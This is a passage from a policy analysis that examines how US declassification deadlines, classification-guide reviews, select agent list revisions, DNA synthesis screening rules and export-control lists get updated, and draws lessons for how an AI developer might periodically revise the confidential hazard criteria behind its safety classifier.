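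Official bodies make similar complaints in milder language. One is the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on which records to release. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) discusses the records of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, including a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the attacks. The commission had wanted its records released, and the Board considered the long wait a symptom of "broader systemic deficiencies". The Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump's administration released the records on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The Board had pressed for this for nearly two decades and had written to the President again that June. Its campaign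 probably contributed more to the release than the automatic declassification date did.

According to ISOO's report for fiscal 2024, agencies employed the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main duty was declassification. Of these, 390 worked on automatic declassification and 539 handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public ask for specific records. Agencies continued to discuss reforming the system through 2024 but did not produce a new policy.

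Paper records remain a particular problem for the military. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) describes an August 2026 Air Force notice that listed a hard-copy backlog of about 140 million pages. The figure may cover only the Air Force or the whole Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). At their 2016 pace, all federal agencies together would need about 16 months to review that many pages.

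On 5 October 2026 Feinberg, the department's deputy secretary, ordered a trial of AI tools to help staff classify and declassify documents. The Air Force has 180 days to introduce a first, limited version. The trial might reduce the cost of review, but it doesn't change the dates or exemptions.

The order appears to have remained in force, unamended, through mid-November 2026. ISOO applied it in its notice of 3 August, and in September the Knight Institute was still calling on Congress to replace presidential control of classification with a statute. The Board's notice of 18 November, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*, reports a discussion of the Air Force's tools and requests from Congress but mentions no new order.

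### Why officials read the pages anyway

The order declassifies records at 25 years whether or not anyone has reviewed them, but in practice the date is a deadline for agencies to finish their review. The order allows an extension for records that an agency accidentally failed to review in time, which makes sense only if its drafters expected agencies to review the rest. The Board also calls the date an "automatic declassification review deadline".

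An agency must exempt specific information and can't withhold a record merely because of its document type. Even if the Panel has agreed that the Army can protect a certain detail of a chemical weapon, a reviewer still has to find that detail in the files. If the reviewer skips a box, the Army loses the chance to use the exemption on anything inside it. Exemptions for whole file series avoid this labour, but they only work where nearly every document is sensitive.

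Before the release date, the agency that holds a record must also identify any information in it that belongs to another agency and might qualify for an exemption, so that it can refer that information to the other agency. Reviewers usually have to read the file to find this information, because a folder's title rarely shows whether it is there. A file about a trade negotiation, for example, could include one paragraph from an intelligence report.

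A 1998 law known as the Kyl–Lott amendment covers nuclear secrets classified as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. Before releasing records, agencies must check them page by page for this information, unless they have determined that the records are highly unlikely to contain any. The order's automatic declassification dates don't apply to this information, but it can turn up in the same boxes as ordinary military papers, so the law also slowed the release of records that had nothing to do with nuclear secrets.

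Officials also have personal reasons to be careful. The order provides penalties both for disclosing secrets and for keeping information classified in breach of the rules. But a mistaken release can become a public scandal and is hard to undo, while few people learn of a harmless page that stays classified. The Knight Institute proposes fines for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. These measures might make officials less cautious, but officials would still have to search for exempt information.

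Each extension of the deadline gave agencies more time to review records, so they had less need to decide which groups of records they could safely release unread. They might instead have released low-risk files in bulk and saved close reading for weapons and intelligence records. This would have made more pages public sooner but led to an occasional serious mistake.

An AI developer wouldn't face the same volume. Its written criteria might run to hundreds of entries, which a small team could read in full before each release date, though the examples used to train the safety classifier could be far more numerous. But entries could still mix publishable and dangerous material, as the old wording of the Marlow entry did. If staff had to search every old entry just before publication for details that were still dangerous, they would be under pressure to ask for more time, as US agencies were.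 A developer can avoid most of that work by putting the general rule and the sensitive details in separate parts when it writes each entry. The order similarly encourages officials to use a separate addendum when only a small amount of a document's information is classified, so that the rest can circulate freely.

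## The five-yearly review of classification guides

Automatic declassification applies mostly to old records, but officials use classification guides to decide whether what they are writing now is classified. A safety classifier similarly applies its developer's rules to each new request. Agencies also restrict access to many of the guides. According to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022), the department keeps most of its guides in two online collections, one unclassified and one Secret, and stores Top Secret guides separately.

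Section 1.9 of Executive Order 13526 requires every agency that can classify information on its own authority to review its classification guides at least every five years. The guides stay in force even if the agency misses the deadline. The Fundamental Classification Guidance Review is therefore the closest precedent for a mandatory periodic review of confidential hazard criteria. In three rounds, agencies have reviewed thousands of guides and dropped hundreds, but have reported few changes to what is classified.

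### What a review involves

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review for Fiscal Year 2022* (2022) lists the five tasks that ISOO set. ODNI had to check that its guides matched current operations and technology, that each item met the legal standard for secrecy, and that staff could get the guides they needed. It also had to check whether recent classification decisions had followed the guides, and take account of inspections and formal challenges.

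ISOO (2022) also gave agencies a checklist, and the Department of Homeland Security's *FY 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* (2022) is a completed copy. Agencies use the checklist to report whether they considered lowering or ending the protection of any information, whether the period of secrecy is still right, and whether exemptions from automatic declassification are still valid. Each guide should also contain nine elements, including an authorised official's signature, a precise statement of what needs protection, the reason, and a date or event for declassification.

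The checklist also covers whether the agency needs new guides, so a review can reveal gaps as well as obsolete secrets. In 2022 the Department of Defense decided it needed 11 new guides. Staff at US European Command, for instance, found information systems that no guide covered. The National Coalition for History reported that in the 2012 round, the Environmental Protection Agency produced its first guide and the Justice Department produced five.

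Large agencies mostly formed working groups of subject experts, security specialists and people who use the guides. At the Missile Defense Agency, security specialists checked that the guides followed the rules, and technical experts checked that the guides' subjects were still relevant. Programme managers then approved the recommendations to keep or cancel each guide, so each programme had a large say over its own guide.

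Few outsiders took part in the 2012 review, although ISOO's instructions called for the "broadest possible range of perspectives". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions in Secrecy*, most agencies consulted nobody outside the agency, and apparently none invited public comment. The federation, a policy research group, thinks this weakened the review, and notes that the Energy Department invited public comment at the beginning and end of a similar review in 1995.

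The process is also slow. ISOO sent its instructions for the 2022 round on 9 December 2021. Homeland Security held its first meeting in February 2022 and finished its report in September, and the Department of Defense submitted its own in December. ISOO (2023) announced in August 2023 that the agencies' reports were online, more than 20 months after it had asked for them, and an AI developer may launch several models in that time.

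### Results of the three rounds

In 2012, 25 agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and cancelled or merged 869 of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* gives separate figures for the Department of Defense and its services. For 2017, the Federation reported a large cut in the number of Navy guides and smaller cuts in the Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President* (2023) gives government-wide figures for 2022, covering 18 agencies.

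| Round | Agency | Guides at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All 25 agencies | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or merged |
| 2012 | Department of Defense | About 2,000 | More than 400 eliminated |
| 2012 | Navy | 988 | 248 eliminated |
| 2012 | Army | 417 | 72 eliminated |
| 2012 | Air Force | 306 | 44 eliminated |
| 2017 | Navy | 936 | 421 left |
| 2017 | Army | 486 | 77 eliminated |
| 2017 | DARPA | 189 | 29 cancelled |
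| 2022 | All 18 agencies | 2,460 | 2,116 left |
| 2022 | Department of Defense | 2,139 | 1,810 left |
| 2022 | Department of Homeland Security | 68 | 68 left |

The total number of guides fell by 344 in 2022, and the Department of Defense accounts for 329 of that drop. Homeland Security cancelled none, though its Coast Guard was planning to merge five guides into one and its Secret Service was planning to merge three.

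The number of guides left after one round doesn't always match the number at the start of the next. After eliminating 248 guides in 2012, the Navy should have had 740, but it began the 2017 round with 936. The Army should have had 345 but began with 486. New programmes need new guides, which could explain much of the growth. Agencies may also have counted differently, or not known how many guides they had. Before the 2022 round, the Air Force studied how many guides were in circulation, and its figure fell from 484 to 295. Totals can also be inconsistent within a single report. The Department of Defense cancelled 283 of its 2,139 guides in 2022 and merged or replaced 92, which would leave 1,764, but the reported total is 1,810.

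The next round of reviews is due in 2027. As of August 2026, ISOO's official page on the reviews, *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)*, did not mention it. If ISOO keeps to its last timetable, it will send agencies instructions around December 2026. A related notice from ISOO (2025) explains how agencies should write their approved exemptions from automatic declassification into their guides.

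### Why the number of guides proves little

An agency can reduce its number of classification guides by merging them, without making any item less secret. In 2018, the National Security Agency began a project to merge 150 guides, containing 3,500 classification decisions, into four by 2024, which would cut its count by 97 per cent. Staff were also removing duplicates and resolving contradictions, which should make the rules easier to apply, but the aim was to clarify guidance rather than release information.

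An agency can also change its rules a great deal without changing the number of guides it reports. The CIA (2012) told ISOO that it kept a single comprehensive guide, so it could declassify a hundred items in it and still report one.

Cancelling a guide has more effect, because officials can no longer cite it to classify anything. But most of the guides agencies cancelled in 2017 covered programmes that had ended or technologies they had stopped using. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the review was mainly housekeeping. Similarly, ODNI dropped 57 guides from 2017 to 2021 for research programmes that had closed or expired, and wrote 25 for new ones. It formally reviewed its 45 active guides in 2022 and changed none.

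In 2022 the Department of Defense reported four changes to the period of secrecy across all its classification guides, three of which made it longer. It neither added nor removed any exemptions from automatic declassification. Homeland Security answered "No" to the questions about downgrading and declassifying information. Because the questions were about what the agency considered, this could mean that staff looked and found nothing to release, or that they didn't look.

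In January 2012 ISOO's director, John Fitzpatrick, asked agencies to report how much information was no longer classified as a result of the review, and to estimate how much they would avoid classifying in future. The Federation of American Scientists found that most agencies did not report how much they had declassified. By 2022 the form required agencies to explain how they ran their working groups and which software they used to mark documents, but not to explain changes to how long information stayed secret.

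Figures for the whole classification system don't show much either. Officials made 43 per cent fewer original classification decisions in 2011 than in 2010, and the totals for 2014 to 2016 were the lowest ISOO had ever reported. ISOO attributed the 2011 fall mainly to greater use of guides, which is plausible, but the fall came before agencies had finished the first review. A retired intelligence official told the Federation of American Scientists that the data were hopelessly inaccurate. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, ISOO stopped publishing government-wide totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor.

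An AI developer that cut its criteria from 400 entries to 300 would have proved equally little. However, it could measure a revision's effect in a way agencies cannot, by giving its system the same harmless and dangerous test requests before and after the revision and counting how many answers changed in each group.

### What agencies did declassify

A few agencies named the information they released. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, declassified two categories: the identification of a company as a contractor for its satellite vehicles, and the fact that the office used real-time command and control telemetry. Operators use these signals to monitor and direct a satellite.

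These changes can matter more than they appear to, because declassifying a single fact can allow the release of many documents that mention it. In 2008, outside the five-yearly review, the government declassified the fact that the office had used radar satellites. That allowed the office, four years later, to release an extensive collection of papers on QUILL, a radar satellite it had flown in 1964. The value of a revised rule may therefore appear only when someone applies it to older material, too late for a count taken at the end of the review.

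Homeland Security reported in 2012 that 157 subtopics no longer needed classification. ODNI had 95 decisions denying foreign nationals access to information, and in 2017 it reduced them to 15. It also declassified the existence of one counterterrorism network. Lifting a restriction on foreign nationals lets allied officials read a document that stays closed to the public, much as trusted access does for vetted researchers. A developer's review should consider widening access in this way as well as removing a restriction entirely.

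Other agencies released nothing. In 2012 the Joint Staff, DARPA and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction, all decided that their information was properly classified. They may have been right, but without an outside check, a reader can't tell whether their reviews were careful.

Two reviews dealt with biology. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Health and Human Services (HHS) Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012) describes the department's only guide, which covers assessments of how terrorists might attack the food supply with biological agents. Officials had used it to classify 20 documents. The review team included a senior official with power to classify, a security officer and a food safety expert who applied the guide. Only one expert used the guide, so that person apparently helped to review it. The team kept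 the guide with administrative amendments and decided that all 20 documents should stay secret.

The same review had a clearer result for six reports by the department's inspector general. Officials declassified them after deciding that their release would no longer cause any harm they could identify or describe. This test is also useful for old hazard entries, because staff must name the harm instead of relying on the original decision.

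The Department of Agriculture also has one guide. In *FY 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)*, Allen (2022) told ISOO on the department's behalf that it had confirmed all eight topics in the guide and had issued no new guidance since 2017. But according to the attached form, experts were revising the guide to define protected items more precisely and add recent security findings about a high-containment laboratory. The department certified its guide as current while its experts were revising it, and the revision probably mattered more than the certification.

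### Inspections of the guides themselves

ISOO separately inspects a sample of guides each year. In fiscal 2024 it examined nine from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, and found all but one deficient. Two did not name the right classifying official or lacked a signature, two did not give a classification level for each item, and one did not set proper dates or events for declassification. Three did not give specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user.

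Nine guides are too few to establish how common such faults are. Even if ISOO had chosen them at random, eight failures out of nine would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 99.7 per cent for the true failure rate. The nine also came from only three agencies, and guides from the same agency may well share faults.

The result also does not show that guides have become worse. In fiscal 2022 ISOO inspected 66 guides, just over 3 per cent of the total. Of these, about 15 per cent had a problem with the official's name or signature, 35 per cent did not give a level for each item, and 12 per cent had faulty declassification dates. In 2024, two of the nine guides had the first fault, two had the second and one had the third, which is not obviously different. "All but one" sounds much worse mainly because it counts every guide with any fault.

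In the 2022 review, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security answered "Yes" for all nine required elements of their guides. ISOO's sample inspections that year suggest that such answers deserve little trust, although ISOO did not break down the failures by agency.

Inspectors mostly check the form of a guide. They can see that an item lacks a reason or a date, but they usually can't tell whether the reason still holds, so a guide could pass even if every secret in it were obsolete. The Marlow virus entry from the earlier example would pass if it had a signature, a reason and a review date, even years after doctors began using the vaccine.

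A sound guide may also have little influence on what officials do. In 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office found that one agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees the office interviewed used it or knew it existed. In 2021, checks at ODNI found at least one marking error in 85 per cent of sampled files. That rate was partly due to stricter checking, but it still shows why reviewers need to test separately how people or machines apply the written rules.

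### Subjects that change faster than the schedule

The Department of Defense faced this problem when its AI office considered writing one classification guide for the whole department. The office decided that keeping such a guide current would take too much work, because AI was developing too quickly and the projects were too varied. It recommended shared principles for the whole department, with detailed rules in the guides for individual programmes. An AI developer could organise its hazard criteria in the same way, so that staff could revise the rules for one technique without reopening the rest.

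Some agencies review their guides much more often than the order requires. ODNI's research arm re-examines its guides twice a year because its programmes can be short and change quickly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, merged all its guidance into one searchable guide in 2017. Staff can propose a correction through the search tool at any time. A working group with members from each part of the agency considers the proposal and sends it to the responsible official. The agency publishes each change once the official approves it and issues a new edition about every six months, so a change takes weeks or months instead of years.

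Each secret item in that guide also comes with an explanation of why it matters, what damage its release could do and, where possible, how staff can discuss the subject without revealing it. This gives a reader something specific to challenge. Formal challenges are otherwise rare, and ODNI and the Department of Agriculture recorded none between 2017 and 2022. The agency's staff can propose corrections because they can read the guide. A developer that copied the process would therefore have to let some vetted researchers read the relevant entries or rely on its own staff to find mistakes.

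## Periodic revision of biological and export-control lists

Anyone can read the US list of select agents and write to the government to dispute an entry. Congress set a two-year interval for reviewing the list, compared with five years for classification guides. But the latest completed review took almost five years, although the experts finished meeting within the first nine months.

### Two departments and a two-year duty

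Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, the Department of Health and Human Services lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. They do this through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), respectively. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the government and put its staff through security checks, so every entry adds to researchers' expenses and workload.

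The Act also requires the health secretary, when deciding which agents to list, to consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether effective drugs and vaccines are available. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), CDC divides these criteria into narrower questions, such as how long the illness's effects last and how heavily it would burden hospitals. Because drugs and vaccines are among the criteria, medical progress is a legal reason to remove an entry. However, a newly licensed vaccine is not an event trigger, so no one has to reopen the entry before the next review.

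In 2018 Congress added a criterion for the agriculture list that requires the secretary to consider whether listing an agent would have a "substantial negative impact" on work towards solutions for the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it. The test still favours caution, because a modest harm to research doesn't count and a large one must exceed the risk by a wide margin. A developer's review of hazard criteria would also need to weigh the harm a restriction does against its benefit, because a reviewer who asks only how dangerous a subject is will nearly always find a reason to keep the entry.

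Both departments must review and republish their lists at least every two years. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) describes the latest review as "initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". On this reading, the two-year limit applies only to the gap between reviews. The department could spend five years on a review, wait almost two more before starting another, and still claim to have met its duty. That fits poorly with the statutory requirement to republish the list every two years. By this count, the next review need not begin until about December 2026, two years after the department published the results of the last.

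### How *Brucella* left the list

Three of the five agents that the departments removed in January 2025 were species of *Brucella*: *B. abortus*, *B. suis* and *B. melitensis*. They cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock and wild animals that people can also catch. It rarely kills people or passes between them, and doctors can treat it with common antibiotics.

The departments had proposed removing the three *Brucella* species in January 2016 but decided a year later to keep them. On 17 March 2020, both departments again asked for public comments on possible removals. CDC received 335 comments, of which 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them. A committee of government experts discussed the comments at seven meetings between 12 June and 11 December 2020. The departments published their formal proposal on 30 January 2024 and their final rules on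 17 December, and the removals took effect on 16 January 2025.

The process took 58 months from the call for comments to the change in the law. The committee met over six of those months, and more than 37 months passed between its last meeting and the proposal. The Covid-19 pandemic began just before the call for comments and probably took up much of CDC's attention. A federal rule also needs an economic analysis and, if it is significant, a review by the White House budget office. An AI developer would avoid those steps, but if it set a deadline only for the expert discussion, the retraining and approval that follow could continue indefinitely.

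The departments also made the job harder by combining changes to the list with changes to a range of laboratory rules in their 2024 proposal. These rules included how to treat contaminated waste water and when to report the discovery of an agent. People who wrote to APHIS largely supported the changes to the list but raised legal and practical objections to many of the laboratory rules. The departments eventually split the package, and CDC said it did so partly to avoid unnecessary delay. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, which announced the removals, described the remaining rules as still under deliberation.

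Supporters of the removals mostly cited the burdens of the restrictions. State vets and livestock associations told CDC that existing brucellosis tests often gave false positives, which threatened farm businesses, and that removal would help researchers produce better tests sooner. Others thought the rules discouraged people from entering the field. APHIS also doubted that *B. abortus* would make a useful weapon, because modern cattle farming limits its spread, an effective vaccine exists, and quarantine works.

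The near-unanimous comments are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because researchers and ranchers burdened by a restriction have good reason to write in, while the people an attack would harm don't know they would be its victims. But the comments do show that many people who worked with the bacteria considered the entry outdated by 2020, and officials who could read those comments still took almost five years to act.

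### When a countermeasure counts as available

The fourth agent, African horse sickness virus, drew only two comments, one on each side. The opponent pointed out that insects that can carry the virus live in the United States, where no vaccine is available. In an outbreak, officials would have to identify the strain and obtain a matching vaccine from abroad, which could take months.

APHIS replied that, under the law, the likelihood of terrorist use matters as well as the severity of a disease. APHIS considered the virus difficult to disseminate because it can't spread between horses without insects. APHIS also argued that the foreign vaccines supported removal, since the department had emergency plans for foreign animal diseases. Both sides agreed that vaccines existed overseas but disagreed about whether that was sufficient.

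The same question could arise over the Marlow virus in the earlier example. Reviewers might delete its entry as soon as any country licensed a vaccine, or wait until health services in most countries had stocked one. The developer should settle this when it writes the entry. Otherwise, reviewers could repeat the argument at every review, and a cautious reviewer could always ask that the vaccine be a little more widely available.

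APHIS had an easier decision on the fifth agent, *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, which causes a disease of maize. The agency received one comment, from someone who favoured removal and thought the organism would be hard to grow in quantity.

Some controls on an agent remained after it was removed from the list. Vets and laboratories must still report brucellosis in livestock, the government continues its programme to eradicate the disease under a different law, and the recommended laboratory precautions for *Brucella* are unchanged. These measures made removal less risky. A developer could likewise rely on its other safeguards, for example by allowing ordinary questions about the Marlow virus while still monitoring accounts for patterns that suggest weapons work.

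The departments also tightened some controls. They moved Nipah virus, which kills a high proportion of the people it infects, into Tier 1, the group of select agents with the strictest security. They decided not to add four hantaviruses, which rodents carry. CDC had proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, but decided against it after public comments and further discussion.

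Nipah virus was on both departments' lists, but APHIS accidentally left the Tier 1 change out of its proposal. It added the change in the final rule so that the two lists would match.

### Urgent additions

The government can revise the select agent list much faster when it wants to add something. On 17 November 2021 CDC added hybrid viruses that scientists make by deliberately giving SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, genetic material for features that made the original SARS virus dangerous. The rule took effect the day CDC published it, and CDC took public comments afterwards.

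US law lets an agency skip advance notice and comment if it has good cause. A newly recognised danger can qualify as good cause, but an obsolete entry rarely does, because it has usually caused the same inconvenience for years and waiting another month makes little difference.

Here are the main changes from three regular reviews, alongside three urgent additions:

| Date of rule | Type of rule | Main additions | Main removals |
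|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | Urgent addition | Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | None |
| October 2012 | Regular review | SARS coronavirus, Lujo virus and Chapare virus | Several agents, including herpes B virus and the fungi that cause valley fever |
| September 2016 | Urgent addition | *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a relative of anthrax | None |
| January 2017 | Regular review | None | None, although the departments had proposed removals |
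| November 2021 | Urgent addition | Hybrids of the two SARS viruses | None |
| December 2024 | Regular review | None | Three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis* |

The removals in the table all came from regular reviews, which is good evidence for having a review duty even if officials meet it late. But the duty may not have been enough by itself. President Obama had ordered the departments in 2010 to consider shortening the list, and that order probably contributed to the large number of removals in 2012.

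Some agents are also harder to remove because they are on both departments' lists. If CDC removes one, APHIS may continue to regulate it, so ending control takes two decisions, whereas either department can start regulating a new agent by itself. A developer would create the same imbalance if its security and biology teams could each add a restriction but both had to approve a deletion. That might be sensible for the most dangerous subjects, but it would be a poor rule for the safety margin around them.

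### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The select agent list also helps determine which orders for synthetic DNA receive extra scrutiny. A customer sends a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it back. Before making the DNA, many suppliers compare the order with "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

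*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes the policies that followed as a series of reactions by government and industry. The health department's first guidance for suppliers, issued in 2010, recommended that they look for sequences of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to regulated agents.

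The department did not issue a broader version until 2023. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, the new guidance recommended screening orders in windows of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. It also defined sequences of concern by what they do, so a sequence that helps an organism cause disease could qualify even if the organism was on no official list. The department wanted suppliers to adopt this definition as soon as practical.

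The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) recommended screening to suppliers in general. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that federally funded life scientists had to buy from suppliers that complied, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply. But the framework postponed the wider definition. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, until 13 October 2026 suppliers could continue to screen 200-nucleotide windows for sequences from select agents or, in international orders, from agents on the US export-control list.

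Linking the screening rule to existing lists had the advantage that any change to those lists would also update the rule. When the government removed *Brucella* from the select agent list, domestic orders for its sequences would no longer have matched a listed agent. The wider definition could have made many of those sequences subject to screening again, since removing *Brucella* from a list didn't change what its genes do. An AI developer could easily create a similar contradiction by deleting an organism's name from its criteria while keeping a general rule that still covers it.

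Under the framework, suppliers could also exempt a sequence that met the definition but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity. This let them correct some false positives without waiting for a new edition, though different suppliers could reach different decisions.

### A 90-day deadline that took 18 months

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August without a new version. In early September 2026 the health department was still promising on its page to provide an update once one became available.

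Nobody seemed sure what suppliers should do in the meantime. The department's page implied that the 2024 framework was awaiting revision, while ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the administration as having scrapped it. ChinaTalk blamed the delay on the government no longer paying attention to biosecurity. According to Legis1, a legislative news service, the Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that officials had neither revised nor replaced the framework. If the order had clearly said that the old rules applied until new ones took effect, suppliers would at least have known which rules to follow.

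The order had also given officials 120 days to replace the policy on dangerous biological research. The virologist Wain-Hobson reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that they published the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It prohibits research in seven broad categories and leaves borderline cases to individual oversight. Wain-Hobson approves of this because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

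The wider screening definition was due to apply from 13 October 2026, although its framework had not yet been replaced. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned that the government had not issued the promised guidance on applying the definition. Suppliers badly needed that guidance because deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence could contribute to disease requires scientific judgement, whereas comparing an order with a list of known sequences is fairly simple.

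The White House issued a replacement on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy and its gaps. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Violators can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, with full enforcement in October 2027.

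The shorter screening window therefore remains, but full enforcement will begin a year later than under the old framework. It is less certain whether the wider definition will remain. NIST will maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, and these will largely determine how far screening extends beyond regulated agents.

This arrangement separates the general policy from its technical details, which should make the details easier to update. But NIST has to do the work "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* in which Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get enough money. Without funding for that work, the required review can easily miss another deadline.

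Other scientists in the same report point out gaps in the policy's scope. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion and notes that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about DNA-making machines already in laboratories, because the policy applies only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Downloaded AI models pose the same problem, because a developer's revisions to its criteria won't change copies it no longer controls.

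### The two-year update in S. 3741

The new policy calls for a review at least every four years, and a future president can revise or abandon it sooner. Senate bill S. 3741, sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would put screening into law. According to Congress Docket, the Commerce Department would have to issue regulations within a year of enactment and "review and update" them at least every two years. The regulations would apply to suppliers serving US customers, whether or not those customers received federal funding.

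Commerce would also maintain a list of sequences of concern. The bill provides for expert consultations, a public docket for outside contributions, and security standards for the data. Confidential hazard criteria could work similarly. A developer might ask the public to report new vaccines or widely published techniques without revealing the exact rules those reports could affect.

The bill also allows expedited provisional additions to the list, possibly with help from software that scans for new hazards, so officials could respond to a new danger without waiting for the two-year review. Someone should have to confirm each provisional addition later, and the final law should set a deadline and specify whether the addition lapses if no one acts by then. The bill also provides exemptions for sequences that pose no hazard, so suppliers wouldn't have to treat every resemblance as a threat.

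The select agent record is a reason to doubt that a two-year duty would produce an update every two years. S. 3741 improves on the older law in one respect, by requiring Commerce to update its regulations as well as review them. But this requirement could encourage token changes if officials found nothing to revise. A better duty would require officials to publish a decision with reasons by the deadline, whether or not they changed anything.

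Congress had not passed the bill by 12 November 2026. NTI wants its sponsors to combine it with a House bill and aim to enact it early in the next Congress. Support extends well beyond biosecurity specialists, and in June the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) nevertheless lists congressional gridlock and the difficulty of keeping any rule adaptable as technology changes among the main obstacles. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. The government needs suppliers' advice when it revises the list because they know more about screening than most officials, but suppliers also pay for every false alarm.

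### Lists that several countries share

Countries also control exports of pathogens and equipment that could help someone make biological weapons. Many coordinate through the Australia Group, an informal association of 42 countries and the European Union that began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on common lists and apply them through their own export laws.

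The group revises its lists by consensus, so one member can block either an addition or a removal. Members usually hold a full meeting each year and can discuss technical changes in between. They sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a proposal succeeds unless someone objects by a set date. Unlike most of the arrangements described so far, this procedure allows a rule to change when nobody responds. An AI developer could use it for routine deletions by sending a proposal to a few qualified reviewers and adopting it if none objected within a month. It would be a poor way to remove a core restriction, because a reviewer who missed the proposal would count as having agreed.

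After countries agree on a change, each still has to write it into its own rules. In November 2020 the US Commerce Department proposed controls on certain software for machines that assemble and synthesise nucleic acids. The Australia Group adopted the controls in May 2021, and the department issued its final rule that October. The process took eleven months, which is slow for software but much quicker than the removal of *Brucella*.

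When the United States dropped all three *Brucella* species and African horse sickness virus from its select agent list, they were still on the group's list. American laboratories could then work with them under fewer restrictions, while exporters still faced controls. This difference can be reasonable, because a foreign buyer may have weaker laboratory security or a hostile government. But a country that wants to keep to the common list can't easily remove an outdated export entry by itself.

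The group has an intermediate category for some plant pathogens. Members don't apply the full controls to these organisms but make exporters aware of them. A developer could create a similar category for subjects it was considering removing from its criteria. The system would answer questions about these subjects while staff watched for signs of misuse and restored the restriction if necessary.

### The Pentagon's unused list

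A review duty can fail more completely when few people depend on the list. Under an export-control statute that later lapsed, Congress required the Department of Defense to maintain the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was supposed to help officials decide which technologies needed protection. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the list rarely informed export-control decisions.

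GAO reported on the list again in 2013. The department had tried to improve how it maintained the list, but the list was still out of date and the department had stopped updating it. GAO recommended that the department decide whether it still needed the list and, if not, ask Congress to remove the requirement to maintain it.

The officials who were supposed to use the Pentagon's list could rely on other lists and their own experts, so they had little reason to press for corrections. An outdated select agent entry, by contrast, burdens laboratories every day, and they complain. An AI developer's hazard criteria are unlikely to fall out of use altogether, because its classifier applies them all the time. But supporting documents could easily go unused and uncorrected, as the Pentagon's list did. A detailed assessment of biological techniques might go out of date while staff continued to change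 the classifier in response to individual complaints. A developer should check whether anyone uses such a document before scheduling a review of it.

### Whether lists grow more easily than they shrink

In its 2012 and 2024 reviews of select agents, the government removed more agents than it added, so the number of entries has not grown steadily. But a list can shrink and still keep obsolete entries much too long. Urgent additions took effect within weeks, while *Brucella* stayed on the list for nine years after the departments first proposed removing it.

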